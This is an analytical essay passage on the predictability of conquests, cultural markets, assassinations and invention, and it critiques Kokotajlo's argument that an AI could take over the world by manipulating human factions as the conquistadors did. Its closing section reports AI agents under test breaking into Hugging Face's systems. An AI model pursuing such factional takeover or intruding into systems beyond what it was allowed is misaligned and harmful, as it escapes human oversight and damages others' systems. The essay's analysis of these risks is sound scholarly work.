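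Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2011), in *Hither Thou Shalt Come, But No Further*, agreed that some of the highest mortality rates were probably too high. They capped all rates at 250 deaths per 1,000, at which about a fifth of settlers would die in their first year, and found that their results became stronger. They objected that Albouy had discarded almost 60 per cent of the sample, and that his results then depended heavily on one country, the Gambia. They also considered his distinction between campaigns and peacetime inconsistent.

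This dispute is mainly about institutions and income, and it weakens the evidence on settlement less. An exaggerated rate in West Africa does not change the table if the true rate would still put the country in the deadliest group. Borrowed rates are a more serious problem because they could put a country in the wrong group. Such errors could not easily explain a contrast as large as that between 32 and 0.5 per cent, but the difference between the first two rows could well be an accident of the data.

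### Cortés, Pizarro and their allies

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell in August 1521. The older account credits the defeat of an empire of millions to the courage, steel and brilliant leadership of a few hundred Spaniards. The historian Matthew Restall (2016) traces this account to the conquerors. Cortés described his deeds in letters to the king, and Cortés's chaplain and secretary, Francisco López de Gómara, used the letters in a book that presented the war as a glorious and predestined conquest. Much of the evidence that the outcome was inevitable therefore comes from people who had reason to present it that way.

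The size of the armies alone makes the older account hard to believe. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo writes that Cortés began the final assault with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 indigenous allies. Spaniards were therefore little more than 1 per cent of the force at most. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo argues that the invasion would have been impossible without these allies. The most important were the people of Tlaxcala, a state that had resisted the Aztecs for decades. They fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them. When the Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan with heavy losses in the summer of 1520, the Tlaxcalans sheltered the survivors. The expedition would have ended if the Tlaxcalans had killed the survivors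 instead.

The Tlaxcalans had their own aims. Carballo explains that a dominant city in the region usually taxed its subjects but left their politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect the direct rule that Spain imposed. They later told the Spanish king that they had always been loyal, and used this claim to bargain for partial self-government. A history they sent to Spain shows local people greeting Cortés with turkeys, while a map by their Otomi neighbours shows Spaniards on horseback beheading people.

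Restall goes further in *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018), arguing that Cortés controlled very little, according to a review by the historian Jorge Cañizares-Esguerra. In his account, the Aztec ruler Montezuma drew the Spaniards along a route that would wear them down, then kept them near his zoo as curiosities. The Tlaxcalans chose the way to the capital and planned the massacre at Cholula, for which Cortés later took responsibility. The final siege was largely a war between local noble factions. HistoryNet reports that Restall considers Cortés "a mediocre captain" who was extremely lucky.

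The evidence for the allies' role is firm, but Montezuma's motives are much harder to establish because most accounts of what he said and did come from his enemies or from people writing decades later. Cañizares-Esguerra admires Restall's book but objects that Restall still blames the Spaniards for nearly all the cruelty, even though his own evidence shows local lords leading massacres and trading captives.

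Disease also helped the Spaniards, but smallpox didn't reach central Mexico until 1520, after Cortés had already entered the capital once. It killed Montezuma's successor and many of the defenders, but it also killed the Spaniards' allies. In a talk reported by ICT, a news outlet covering indigenous affairs, Restall attributed the Aztec defeat to disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel. A passage reproduced by Far Outliers (2012), a history blog, gives the same three causes and adds that expeditions like those of Cortés and Pizarro would have been more likely to fail if any one of them had been missing.

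Francisco Pizarro reached Inca territory with 168 soldiers in 1532. He was lucky to arrive during an epidemic and just as one brother had defeated another in a civil war over the throne. Pizarro ambushed the winner, Atahualpa, held him for an enormous ransom and executed him in 1533. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, the Spaniards then marched on the capital, Cuzco, forming alliances with local peoples on the way. Even after they captured the city, Manco Inca, whom they had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled and wiped out four columns of reinforcements. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

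Spain might well have conquered central Mexico even if Cortés had drowned on the way. Smallpox would probably have arrived anyway, Tlaxcala was already hostile to the Aztecs, and Spain could have sent other expeditions. It was much easier to predict that Spain would eventually extend its power to Mexico than that it would do so in 1521, under Cortés, with Tlaxcala on the winning side.

### Conquistadors as precedents for AI

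In his essay, Kokotajlo uses these conquests to argue that a fairly small AI could take over the world in "mildly favorable circumstances". He was responding to a model of military conflict that he later called simplistic in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. He argues that Cortés and Pizarro began with a tiny fraction of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, fought among themselves, and had better, but not overwhelmingly better, technology.

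Kokotajlo's third example is Afonso de Albuquerque, who led Portuguese forces in the Indian Ocean from 1506 to 1515. Usually with about a thousand European soldiers, Afonso captured ports that controlled important trade routes. His opponents were much richer and had gunpowder, and some had more cannons than he did. Local allies were again crucial, but the example supports Kokotajlo's argument because neither plague nor civil war, two of the most obvious explanations for the victories in America, explains Afonso's success.

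Kokotajlo doubts that technology alone was enough. He thinks that if Cortés had given all his equipment to 500 local warriors and trained them to use it, they would not have conquered Mexico. He suggests that the conquistadors were also better at strategy and diplomacy because they had practised. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands, Portugal had spent a century building forts around Africa, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés. By analogy, an AI might win without miraculous weapons by advising one human faction against another and gradually becoming that faction's real ruler.

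Several readers objected that disease explained much of what happened in the Americas. Kokotajlo first accepted a qualification, that such conquests happen "in times of chaos & disruption". After reading three long histories, he withdrew the qualification and said his original claims were correct. Afonso's victories show that Europeans could win without an epidemic. But he seized ports and did not conquer or displace the peoples around them, so his victories are not evidence that a thousand men could have conquered Mexico without an epidemic.

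If the Tlaxcalans made many of the decisions, as in Restall's account, the Spaniards' success owed less to superior cunning. Kokotajlo anticipates a similar objection and argues that his conclusion is even stronger if the conquistadors had no advantage in cunning, because they needed even less to win. That is reasonable if the claim is only that a small force can sometimes win, but it does not make victory more predictable. The smaller the Spaniards' own advantage, the more the result depended on rivalries, timing and other people's choices, and the harder it would have been to forecast.

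Kokotajlo claims only that such conquests are "occasionally possible", and says that his cases prove nothing about AI. One genuine example is enough to show that such a conquest is possible, but estimating how often they happen also requires counting the attempts that failed.

### The expeditions that failed

Kokotajlo considers whether he cherry-picked his cases and concludes that he did not. He argues that three such conquests from one small region in one short period can hardly be a coincidence, and that the conquistadors did not have many failures. He had not heard of Afonso on the morning he began the essay, but he guessed from the first two cases that there would be a third, looked for one and found it.

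He is probably right that the three had some advantage in common. But his search was for another success, and a fair test would have chosen expeditions before checking how they ended. There were plenty of failures:

- In 1521 warriors in Florida fatally wounded Juan Ponce de León, who had come to found a colony.
- Lucas Vázquez de Ayllón took about 600 colonists to the coast of what is now Georgia or South Carolina in 1526, and only about 150 returned.
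- Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in Mexico in 1520, led about 300 men inland in Florida in 1528. Four of them eventually reached Mexico.
- Hernando de Soto, who had been with Pizarro in Peru, spent the years from 1539 in what is now the south-eastern United States with more than 600 men. He died there, about half his men did too, and they founded nothing.

Pizarro had also turned back from two earlier expeditions towards Peru. Afonso failed to take Calicut in 1510 and Aden in 1513, so Portugal never closed the Red Sea route to its rivals. Portuguese ships lost to the Chinese navy in 1521 and 1522.

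Fame can greatly distort a reference class. Suppose 100 expeditions set out and 20 succeed. If popular histories describe 90 per cent of the successes but only 10 per cent of the failures, a reader will encounter 18 successes and 8 failures, and the success rate will seem to be 69 per cent instead of 20. The cases also influenced one another, since Pizarro copied Cortés, so three successes provide less evidence than three independent ones would.

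The settler-mortality study avoids part of this problem by including dozens of colonies, most of them far less famous than Mexico or Peru. But its sample includes only former colonies. The researchers say, correctly, that this causes no bias for their purpose, because they were studying the effects of different kinds of colonisation. A study of whether Europeans would conquer a given society would also have to include Japan, Thailand and other countries that Europeans never colonised.

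The definition of success matters just as much. Europeans won an important battle in most of the places in this history, but they became the majority in only a handful of regions, most of which were British colonies or former British colonies at the time. A forecaster can count India as a successful conquest, but not as evidence that settlers replace the people they conquer.

### What people could have predicted

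By about 1850, an informed observer could have forecast fairly reliably that indigenous people would probably lose most of their land and become a minority where four conditions held: settlers could expect to survive, indigenous people were few or had suffered severe epidemics, hundreds of thousands of migrants were on their way, and a government was willing to take land for the migrants. The United States, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Argentina all followed this pattern. However, historians identified these conditions after seeing the results, and five related cases are a small number for testing four conditions.

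The forecast also depended on predicting migration, much as a climate projection depends on predicting emissions. In 1750, after nearly 150 years of English settlement, most colonists still lived near the Atlantic coast, and the Comanche were expanding. An observer who knew all about European guns and smallpox would have had no good way to foresee steamships, railways and the tens of millions of people who would leave Europe over the next 150 years.

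The timing varied greatly even where the outcome was the same. British settlers took nearly all of Tasmania within about thirty years of arriving in 1803, while the Mapuche kept their independence for more than three centuries. No one could have deduced from differences in weapons and immunity to disease that the British would sign a treaty with Māori but none with Aboriginal Australians. When the settler John Batman made a private agreement with Aboriginal people for land near present-day Melbourne in 1835, the governor of New South Wales declared it void.

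Governments took indigenous land as a matter of policy, and people at the time argued about whether they should. In 1830 the US House of Representatives passed the Indian Removal Act by 102 votes to 97. The government then forced tens of thousands of people west of the Mississippi, and thousands died, including perhaps 4,000 Cherokee. In New Zealand, Parliament passed a law in 1863 under which the government confiscated more than a million hectares, some of it from Māori who had not fought against the Crown. Better weapons made such policies easier to enforce, but the Removal Act would have failed if three representatives had switched their votes. Pressure from settlers might well have produced another law later, with different terms and affecting different people.

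The displaced peoples survived, although some communities were destroyed. The US census counted about 237,000 American Indians in 1900. In 2020, 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, alone or with another ancestry. The increase partly reflects changes in how people describe themselves. Nearly 890,000 people identified as Māori in New Zealand's 2023 census, and the Australian Bureau of Statistics estimated that there were about 984,000 Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people in 2021. More than 1.7 million people in Chile identified as Mapuche in 2017.

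Some of the losses from displacement have also proved partly reversible. India regained its independence in 1947. Since the 1990s, New Zealand governments have returned some land and paid compensation for breaches of the Treaty of Waitangi. In 2020 the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that, for purposes of criminal law, a large part of eastern Oklahoma was still the reservation promised to the Creek Nation in the nineteenth century.

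## Social rates and hit songs

The European settlement of the Americas and Australasia came from millions of separate decisions to emigrate, and nobody in 1750 could have predicted how many people would go. Yet some totals of private decisions hardly change from year to year. In the early nineteenth century, Pierre-Simon Laplace remarked that the number of letters the Paris post office could not deliver was about the same every year. In the 1830s the Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet found similar regularities in marriages, crimes and suicides, and proposed a "social physics" to study them.

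The English historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who popularised these findings, listed 266, 256, 247, 213 and 229 suicides in London for 1846 to 1850. Some of his readers thought such steady numbers left no room for free will. But if each Londoner had a tiny, constant and independent risk of suicide, a count averaging 242 would typically vary by the square root of 242, or about 16. The real counts varied by about 21, and with only five years of data the difference means little. Large numbers therefore explain why the total is steady if the average risk is steady, but not why the average risk should stay the same when different people are making the decision each year. Strevens, who hoped that the mathematics of wheels and rabbits would extend to social statistics, considers the reason for their steadiness an unsolved problem.

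The German economist Wilhelm Lexis checked many such series in the 1870s and found that most varied more than independent decisions would allow. The share of boys among newborns was a rare exception. The extra variation comes from causes that affect many people at once. Americans held about 2,016,000 weddings in 2019. If couples decided independently, that number would vary by only about 1,400 a year, but it fell by about 339,000 in 2020, during the pandemic.

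A rate can also move to a new level and stay there. Annual suicides in England and Wales fell from 5,714 in 1963 to 3,693 in 1975, while suppliers replaced poisonous coal gas in homes with natural gas.

### Eight charts for the same songs

People choosing music often look at the charts, whereas couples seldom look up national marriage figures before deciding to marry. In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested what difference the charts make. They built a website called Music Lab with 48 songs by little-known bands and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for American teenagers. Visitors could listen to any song, rate it from one to five stars and then download it.

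A fifth of the visitors, the independent group, saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" of about 700 people each, where they also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every count began at zero, so all eight worlds started from the same conditions. The researchers measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the independent group, where nobody could copy anyone else.

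The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is based on the average difference in market share between two songs. It is 0 if all songs are equally popular and close to 1 if a single song gets every download. They measured unpredictability by averaging the difference in a song's market share across all 28 pairs of worlds, then averaging the results for the 48 songs. For example, a song with 2, 4 and 9 per cent of downloads in three worlds would have differences of 2, 5 and 7 points, or 4.7 on average. Each world had only about 20 downloads per song, so the charts would have differed somewhat by chance even without copying. To allow for this, the researchers split the independent group into random halves 1,000 times and measured how much the halves differed.

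They ran the experiment twice, with about 7,000 people each time. The first version showed the songs in a grid in random order, with download counts beside them. The second showed them in a single column, with the most downloaded at the top. Both times, all eight worlds had more unequal charts than the independent group, and songs' market shares differed more between worlds than between the random halves. Both effects were stronger in the second version, though part of the increase may have come from people clicking on whatever was at the top of the list.

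Salganik and colleagues found that the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, ranked 26th of the 48 songs in quality, yet it came first in one world and 40th in another. The charts were lopsided in every world, so that pattern was predictable, but it was often impossible to predict which songs would become hits.

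*Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reported similar results from 2,930 new participants, most of them older. Salganik and Watts suggest that copying may help explain why eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. Alternatively, the publishers may simply have misjudged what readers wanted. Sales figures can't show which explanation is right, because real history happens only once.

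### Pólya's urn

In the 1920s, the mathematician George Pólya studied an urn that shows how copying can produce shares that are stable but unpredictable. The urn starts with one red ball and one blue ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. Each draw is like a new visitor copying the choice of a random earlier visitor.

The chance that the first ball is red is 1/2. The urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance that the second is also red is 2/3. Two reds in a row therefore have a probability of 1/3, and so do two blues, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. The same evenness holds after any number of draws. A particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, and there are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives

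P(k reds in n draws) = 1/(n + 1)

for every k from 0 to n. After 1,000 draws, 3 reds are exactly as likely as 500.

The share of red balls nevertheless settles down in each run. In an urn of N balls, adding one more changes the share by less than 1/N, so the changes soon become tiny. If 70 per cent of the balls are red, 70 per cent of new balls will also be red on average, so the share has no tendency to rise or to fall back towards a half. Over many runs, the final shares are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent.

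If the person put each ball back without adding another, the draws would be independent, and the share of reds in 1,000 draws would fall between 47 and 53 per cent about 95 per cent of the time. In Pólya's urn, the share falls in that range about 6 per cent of the time. Any two draws from the urn have a correlation of one third, so the average of a million draws is no more reliable than the average of three independent ones.

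The earliest draws matter most. If the first ball drawn is red, red has a 75 per cent chance of ending up in the majority. This is path dependence, in which a process reinforces early chance events until they shape the final result. A forecaster who waits can predict the final share of red much more accurately. Once the urn contains 100 balls, 70 of them red, that share will very probably end up between 60 and 80 per cent.

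Starting with more balls also makes the result more predictable. With 50 of each colour at the start, the final share is typically within about 5 percentage points of 50%. If the starting balls represent people's tastes before they see anyone else's choice, copying makes the outcome hard to predict only when those tastes are weak compared with the influence of the first few choices.

### Do the better songs recover?

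People copy each other less faithfully than in the urn model. Suppose 20 per cent of listeners would choose a song on their own, but early luck has given it a 60 per cent share. If new listeners give equal weight to their own taste and to popularity, 40 per cent of them will choose it, so its share will fall and keep falling towards 20 per cent. Van de Rijt (2019) argues in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* that undeserved leads usually shrink in this way.

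He divided the downloads in each Music Lab world into an earlier and a later half, and correlated the song ranking in each half with the ranking in the independent group. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The table averages his results over the eight worlds. The last column gives the correlation for a sample of similar size from the independent group, which shows how closely the rankings would match without copying.

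| Version of the experiment | Earlier half | Later half | Later half, no copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Sorted by popularity | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

The correlation rose in 15 of the 16 worlds, and van de Rijt concludes that the correction was close to complete. This is true of the first version of the experiment, but in the second, where influence was stronger, a clear gap remained at the end.

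He also re-examined a later study in which Salganik and Watts secretly reversed the charts, so that the most popular song appeared last, with the lowest download count. The better songs gained ground in every pair he checked. Among the later participants, the song originally at the top beat the one originally at the bottom by 99 downloads to 58 in one world, but by only 75 to 74 in the other.

In his own experiment, people chose between two options in seven categories, including art, music and wallpaper. He gave the less attractive option a false head start of about 110 choices to 10. After about 3,500 people had chosen, the more attractive option was ahead in all seven categories.

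Recovery can still be too slow to matter, because a song that eventually loses its lead could keep it for as long as anyone wants to buy the song. In the simple model above, if listeners give popularity a weight of w and their own taste a weight of 1 − w, the undeserved part of a song's share shrinks in proportion to 1/n^(1 − w), where n is the total number of choices. Halving the undeserved part takes four times as many choices with equal weights, and about a thousand times as many with w = 0.9.

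### Which party favours robot lawyers?

Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) used parallel worlds to study political opinions in *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*. They asked 2,271 Americans, half of them Democrats and half Republicans, whether they agreed with up to 20 statements on unfamiliar subjects such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. In eight of the ten worlds, participants saw which party's supporters had been more likely to agree so far. In the other two, they saw nothing about earlier answers.

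The researchers correctly predicted that this information would drive the parties apart. The average gap between them was 21 to 29 percentage points with the information, depending on how strongly participants identified with their party, and about 8 to 11 points without it. But on 13 of the 20 statements, the party more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Between any two of the eight worlds, the parties' positions were reversed 49 per cent of the time, about as often as expected by chance.

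The answers of the first ten people predicted later answers fairly well, with a correlation of 0.67. The independent group's answers predicted them less well, with a correlation that Macy and colleagues give as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another. Since 0.43 squared is about 0.18, the lower number may be the share of the variation explained. If so, the correlation was 0.43, and the first ten people's answers were better predictors by a smaller margin than the 0.18 figure suggests.

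The experiment made early leads unusually hard to reverse. In Music Lab, each download of an unpopular song raised its count and weakened the signal that it was unpopular. In this experiment, participants learned only which party was ahead, so a lead of one point looked the same as a lead of forty. The researchers chose this design, arguing that people usually know which party supports a policy but not by how much. They found no sign that the worlds were becoming more alike, but could not rule out that this would happen over a longer period.

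The researchers also ran a second version with 2,310 people, who could win $100 by predicting which party would be more likely to agree. Participants often predicted against the trend, which weakened the influence of earlier answers. The independent group's answers then became a better predictor of the result (a correlation of 0.69) than those of the first ten people (0.42). The researchers had picked statements on which few people already had firm opinions, and they don't claim that party positions on subjects such as abortion are accidents.

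Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2024), in *The marginal majority effect*, explain why leads lasted in some of these experiments but not in others by looking at how much more likely people are to choose an option once it moves from just behind to just ahead. Suppose 45 per cent of people would choose option A and 55 per cent option B if the two were equally popular, a 10-point difference in appeal. If taking the lead raises A's chance of being chosen by 20 points, from 35 to 55 per cent, A can stay ahead indefinitely with about 55 per cent of the choices, even though people like it less. If the jump is only 6 points, from 42 to 48 per cent, a narrow lead for A will disappear.

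The researchers proved that the less appealing option can keep a lasting majority whenever the jump is larger than the difference in appeal. They then checked 57 questions from three experiments, including van de Rijt's and the political one. The less appealing option finished ahead in at least one world in 27 of the 28 cases where the jump was larger, but in only 5 of the other 29. Some runs had just 100 participants, so a few of these majorities might have disappeared if the runs had continued. A forecaster who can measure the jump and the difference in appeal could at least tell whether a market or a debate is likely to be sensitive to its first few participants.

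### Assassins who missed

A song becomes a hit only if many people copy one another, but a single death can change a government in a day. In November 1939, Hitler left a Munich beer hall about 13 minutes before a bomb exploded beside the place where he had been speaking. Historians can only guess what would have happened if he had stayed.

*Hit or Miss?* (Jones and Olken, 2009) addresses this problem by studying 298 attempts to kill national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 were fatal. Whether someone tries to kill a leader depends on the state of the country, but whether the attempt succeeds is largely luck. Countries where an attempt failed can therefore serve as a comparison group for countries where one succeeded.

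A country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat was assassinated than after a failed attempt, and the effect was still visible ten years later. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions. Jones and Olken also found that assassinations affected the intensity of small-scale conflicts, but the evidence on war is weaker.

The comparison does not show what would have happened without any attempt. An autocrat who survives may crack down on opponents, in which case part of the 13-point gap comes from failed attempts making democracy less likely. Success may also depend on more than luck, because plotters may find it easier to kill the leader of a regime that is already falling apart. The estimate is imprecise too, since it rests on only 59 deaths. Most autocracies stayed autocracies even when the assassin succeeded, so a forecaster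 who knew that a dictator was about to be assassinated should still have predicted that the country would not be a democracy the following year.

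## Inventions and technology costs

An assassination can change a country's history because no two leaders rule in quite the same way. An inventor's death may matter less, because other people are often working on the same invention. On 14 February 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer applied for a patent on the telephone, and Elisha Gray's lawyer filed a notice describing almost the same design. If Bell had died in 1875, people would probably have had telephones nearly as soon.

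Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) draw a much larger conclusion from such cases in *The future of AI is already written*. They run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have largely fixed the future of technology, so the same inventions will appear in much the same order whatever people decide. They compare humanity to a stream running down into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop.

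Inventions depend on earlier ones. Nobody could make a telescope before learning to grind lenses. Once the prerequisites exist, they argue, invention soon follows, which is why different people often invent the same thing at about the same time. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently found the same way to smelt aluminium. Societies with no contact also develop similar technologies and institutions. When Cortés reached Mexico, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, hereditary nobles and tax officials. Attempts to suppress very useful technologies, they add, have failed. They conclude that somebody will build AI that replaces workers, because it will eventually be far more competitive than AI that assists them, and that the only real choice is whether to hasten this or wait for others to do it.

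### How often do people invent the same thing?

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that several people had made independently. Another sociologist, Robert Merton, had found 261 such cases by 1961. Barnett and colleagues quote his claim that discoveries made only once are the exceptions that need explaining.

A list of independent discoveries doesn't show how common they are, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects studies that tried to count both. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once, but only 1.2 per cent said it had already happened to their current project. If people were on average halfway through, the risk for a whole project was about 2.5 per cent. Biologists who work out the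 shapes of proteins deposit their results in a database before publication, so researchers can see when two teams were working on the same protein. This happened with 2.9 per cent of proteins.

In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter got a very different answer. He took about 190 inventions dated between 1800 and 1970 from Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had worked on each one.

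| What the researchers counted | Share with more than one discoverer |
|---|---|
| Academic projects, 1966 survey | about 2.5% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| US patents, from disputes decided 1998–2014 | about 0.02% |
| Historic inventions, multiple successes or near-successes | 38% |
| Historic inventions, also counting failed attempts and early descriptions | 55% |

Importance probably explains most of the gap. The proteins that looked most promising attracted far more teams than the rest, and Clancy found similar signs in patents. The difference matters a great deal over time. If an abandoned idea has a 3 per cent chance each year of occurring to someone else, there is a 54 per cent chance that nobody will publish it within twenty years. At 10 per cent a year, the chance that it stays unpublished falls to 12 per cent. Clancy concludes that major discoveries are fairly sure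 to be made by someone, while minor ones depend on who happens to be working on them. He worries most about ideas whose importance becomes clear only afterwards, since few people look for them. Potter is less worried, because his list includes some inventions of that kind and the overall rate is still high, but he calls this weak evidence.

A list of completed inventions does not show how many possible inventions people missed. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton combined several lists into 1,546 cases. The numbers with two, three or more discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, which Haldane also assumed for the number of a mutant's offspring. Kelly takes such patterns as a sign of inevitability. But a Poisson distribution also includes cases with zero discoverers, which here are possible inventions that nobody made. If 38 per cent of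 completed inventions had at least two successful inventors, the average number of inventors per possible invention would be about 0.9, and about 41 per cent of possible inventions would have had none in that period. The true share could be quite different, because some problems attract many more people than others. Still, frequent duplication is compatible with many missed inventions.

### The same invention, or a similar one

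Whether an invention counts as a duplicate depends on how broadly one describes it. Ogburn and Thomas drew heavy criticism for being vague about this, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*. Potter sets out his rules, but they are generous. His broadest count includes a 1926 patent for a transistor that its inventor probably never built and could not have made to work with the materials of the time. He also admits that he often had to guess whether two inventors worked independently. Thomas Hancock, for example, developed his process for hardening rubber after examining a sample of Charles Goodyear's.

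Kelly accepts that only the general idea of an invention is inevitable. Historians have found 23 inventors of incandescent bulbs before Thomas Edison, and their bulbs varied in filament shape, wiring and base. During the Second World War, six isolated teams worked out a formula for the conditions that sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Two of them used it in their experiments, and only one of them built the bomb. A forecaster in 1935 might therefore have predicted the formula but not which country would have nuclear weapons first.

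Duplicate inventors also protect an invention if a few of them stop work, but not if most do. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 20 per cent chance of success within a decade. The chance that at least one succeeds is 89 per cent, or 87 per cent if one team gives up. If a law or a loss of funding stops nine of them, the chance falls to 20 per cent. Merton (1963) made this point himself in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*. Historians know who solved a problem but seldom how many people tried and failed, so he thought discoveries were inevitable only under conditions nobody had yet identified. He warned that if funders supported only one or two teams to avoid duplication, a discovery might no longer be inevitable, at least for some time.

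Events that separated whole scientific communities are a better test than races between individuals. Clancy describes a study of the First World War, which cut scientists in the Allied countries off from those in Germany and its allies. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also developed different specialities during the Cold War. Persi Diaconis, whose model of coin tossing predicted the same-side bias, had spent twenty years on a problem that no American could help him with. After the Soviet Union opened up, he found that mathematicians there had worked extensively on such problems.

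### Inventions that came late

Lists of simultaneous inventions also leave out inventions that nobody made, or nobody used, for centuries after they became possible. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago notes that the Aztecs put wheels on toys but not on carts. He also cites Roman concrete, which builders forgot how to make for nearly two thousand years, and a Greek machine that predicted the movements of the heavens, which had no equal until at least the fourteenth century. A University of Houston series on the history of engineering adds feedback control. Greek engineers in Egypt used it to keep oil lamps and wine bowls full, and then it disappeared for about two thousand years.

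Crawford (2022), who has asked why people waited so long for the bicycle and the cotton gin, argues that an invention is late only if it was already technically possible and had a market. The Aztecs had no large animals to pull carts, so perhaps wheels were of little use to them. Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows and handcarts. Nobody can settle the matter now, but if a wheel's usefulness depends so much on local conditions, then convergence does too.

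The comparison between Mexico and Spain is also selective. Barnett and colleagues list what the two societies had in common, but Spain had ocean-going ships, steel and horses, which Mexico lacked and which all mattered in 1519. The timing differed greatly too, since states appeared in Mesopotamia roughly three thousand years before they appeared in Mexico. Barnett and colleagues support the comparison with the similar eyes of people and octopuses, but convergent evolution is reliable mainly when every small step is useful, and many inventions are worthless until they are nearly finished. Separate societies do seem to arrive at farming, writing and government more often than chance would suggest. That supports forecasts of what people will eventually invent, but the dates could be off by centuries or millennia.

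### Bans, substitutes and deadlines

Barnett and colleagues give several examples of failed attempts to suppress technology. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict strong encryption by classifying it as a munition, and gave up within five years as the software spread over the internet. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printers but could not stop Protestantism.

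The paper uses only examples in which suppression failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. The most important example, nuclear weapons, only partly supports the paper's argument. Governments could not prevent the invention, but more than eighty years after the first test only nine countries have the weapons, although many others could have built them. South Africa built several and then dismantled them.

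*Unpredictable Details, Predictable Outcomes* discusses two apparent exceptions. Heavy regulation nearly ended the building of nuclear power stations in the United States, and nobody is known to have cloned a human being. The paper argues that people could easily do without nuclear power because coal, gas and dams supply electricity at a similar price, and that human cloning, which has been possible for only about one generation, would take decades or centuries to give any country a meaningful advantage. It therefore limits its claim to technologies that bring quick and overwhelming economic or military advantages.

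Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, calls their position "technocalvinism", after the theologian John Calvin's belief that God has already decided who will be saved. He objects that the narrower claim is unfalsifiable, because any technology that people develop is taken to have offered a decisive advantage, and any that they don't is taken to have lacked one. Barnett and colleagues made the same complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Drago's objection seems fair as things stand, but the claim could be made testable if someone said in advance how large an advantage counts as decisive and how long a ban must last to count as prevention. Climate scientists similarly stated their assumptions about emissions before anyone checked their projections.

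The deadline matters because even an imperfect ban can delay a technology for many years. Suppose that under a ban there is a 5 per cent chance each year that someone will develop the technology anyway. Someone will almost certainly invent it eventually, but there is an even chance that this will take more than 13 years. Barnett and colleagues would call that a mere delay, but those years could be what matters most to people trying to make the technology safe.

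Drago believes that people can also steer technology by developing a better alternative first. Governments subsidised solar and wind power for decades before these sources could compete with fossil fuels, as they often can now. He says renewable sources produce close to half of all electricity, but their share of output is nearer a third, and "close to half" better describes their share of generating capacity. His example fits the claim about substitutes, but it shows that people can create a substitute deliberately. For AI, he recommends tools that make workers more productive, and expects a large market among people who want to keep their jobs. He concedes that this market may need help soon, because people who have lost their jobs can't buy much.

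Other critics emphasise the effects of single decisions. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of five incoming American missiles was a false alarm. If he had reported the attack as real and his superiors had retaliated, technological development might have stopped for a very long time. The same critics note that China had movable type centuries before Europe, but printing changed Europe more because printers there needed only a few dozen letters. Even an invention that was bound to appear can have very different effects in different places.

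A forecast that somebody will invent a technology does not settle how widely others will use it. This is also the weak point in the final step, from AI that can do every job to AI that does every job. Barnett and colleagues observe that a thousand robots could clean a thousand rooms without any workers, whereas a better vacuum cleaner still needs someone to push it. This is persuasive where customers care only about price and results. But a law can require a human judge however cheap the alternative becomes, and some people will pay more for a human teacher or nurse.

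Believing that a technology is inevitable can help bring it about. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that people who are convinced AI will transform society feel pressure to build it first. Mechanize's essay ends by inviting software engineers to join the company. If enough talented people accept the essay's argument, AI will arrive sooner, whether or not the argument is sound.

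### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, two AI companies paused some of their training, which is new evidence on whether such companies can hold back. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later paused some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. According to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the pause covered training aimed at release and lasted two weeks, and the company held off its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), said it had stopped external cybersecurity tests and paused riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

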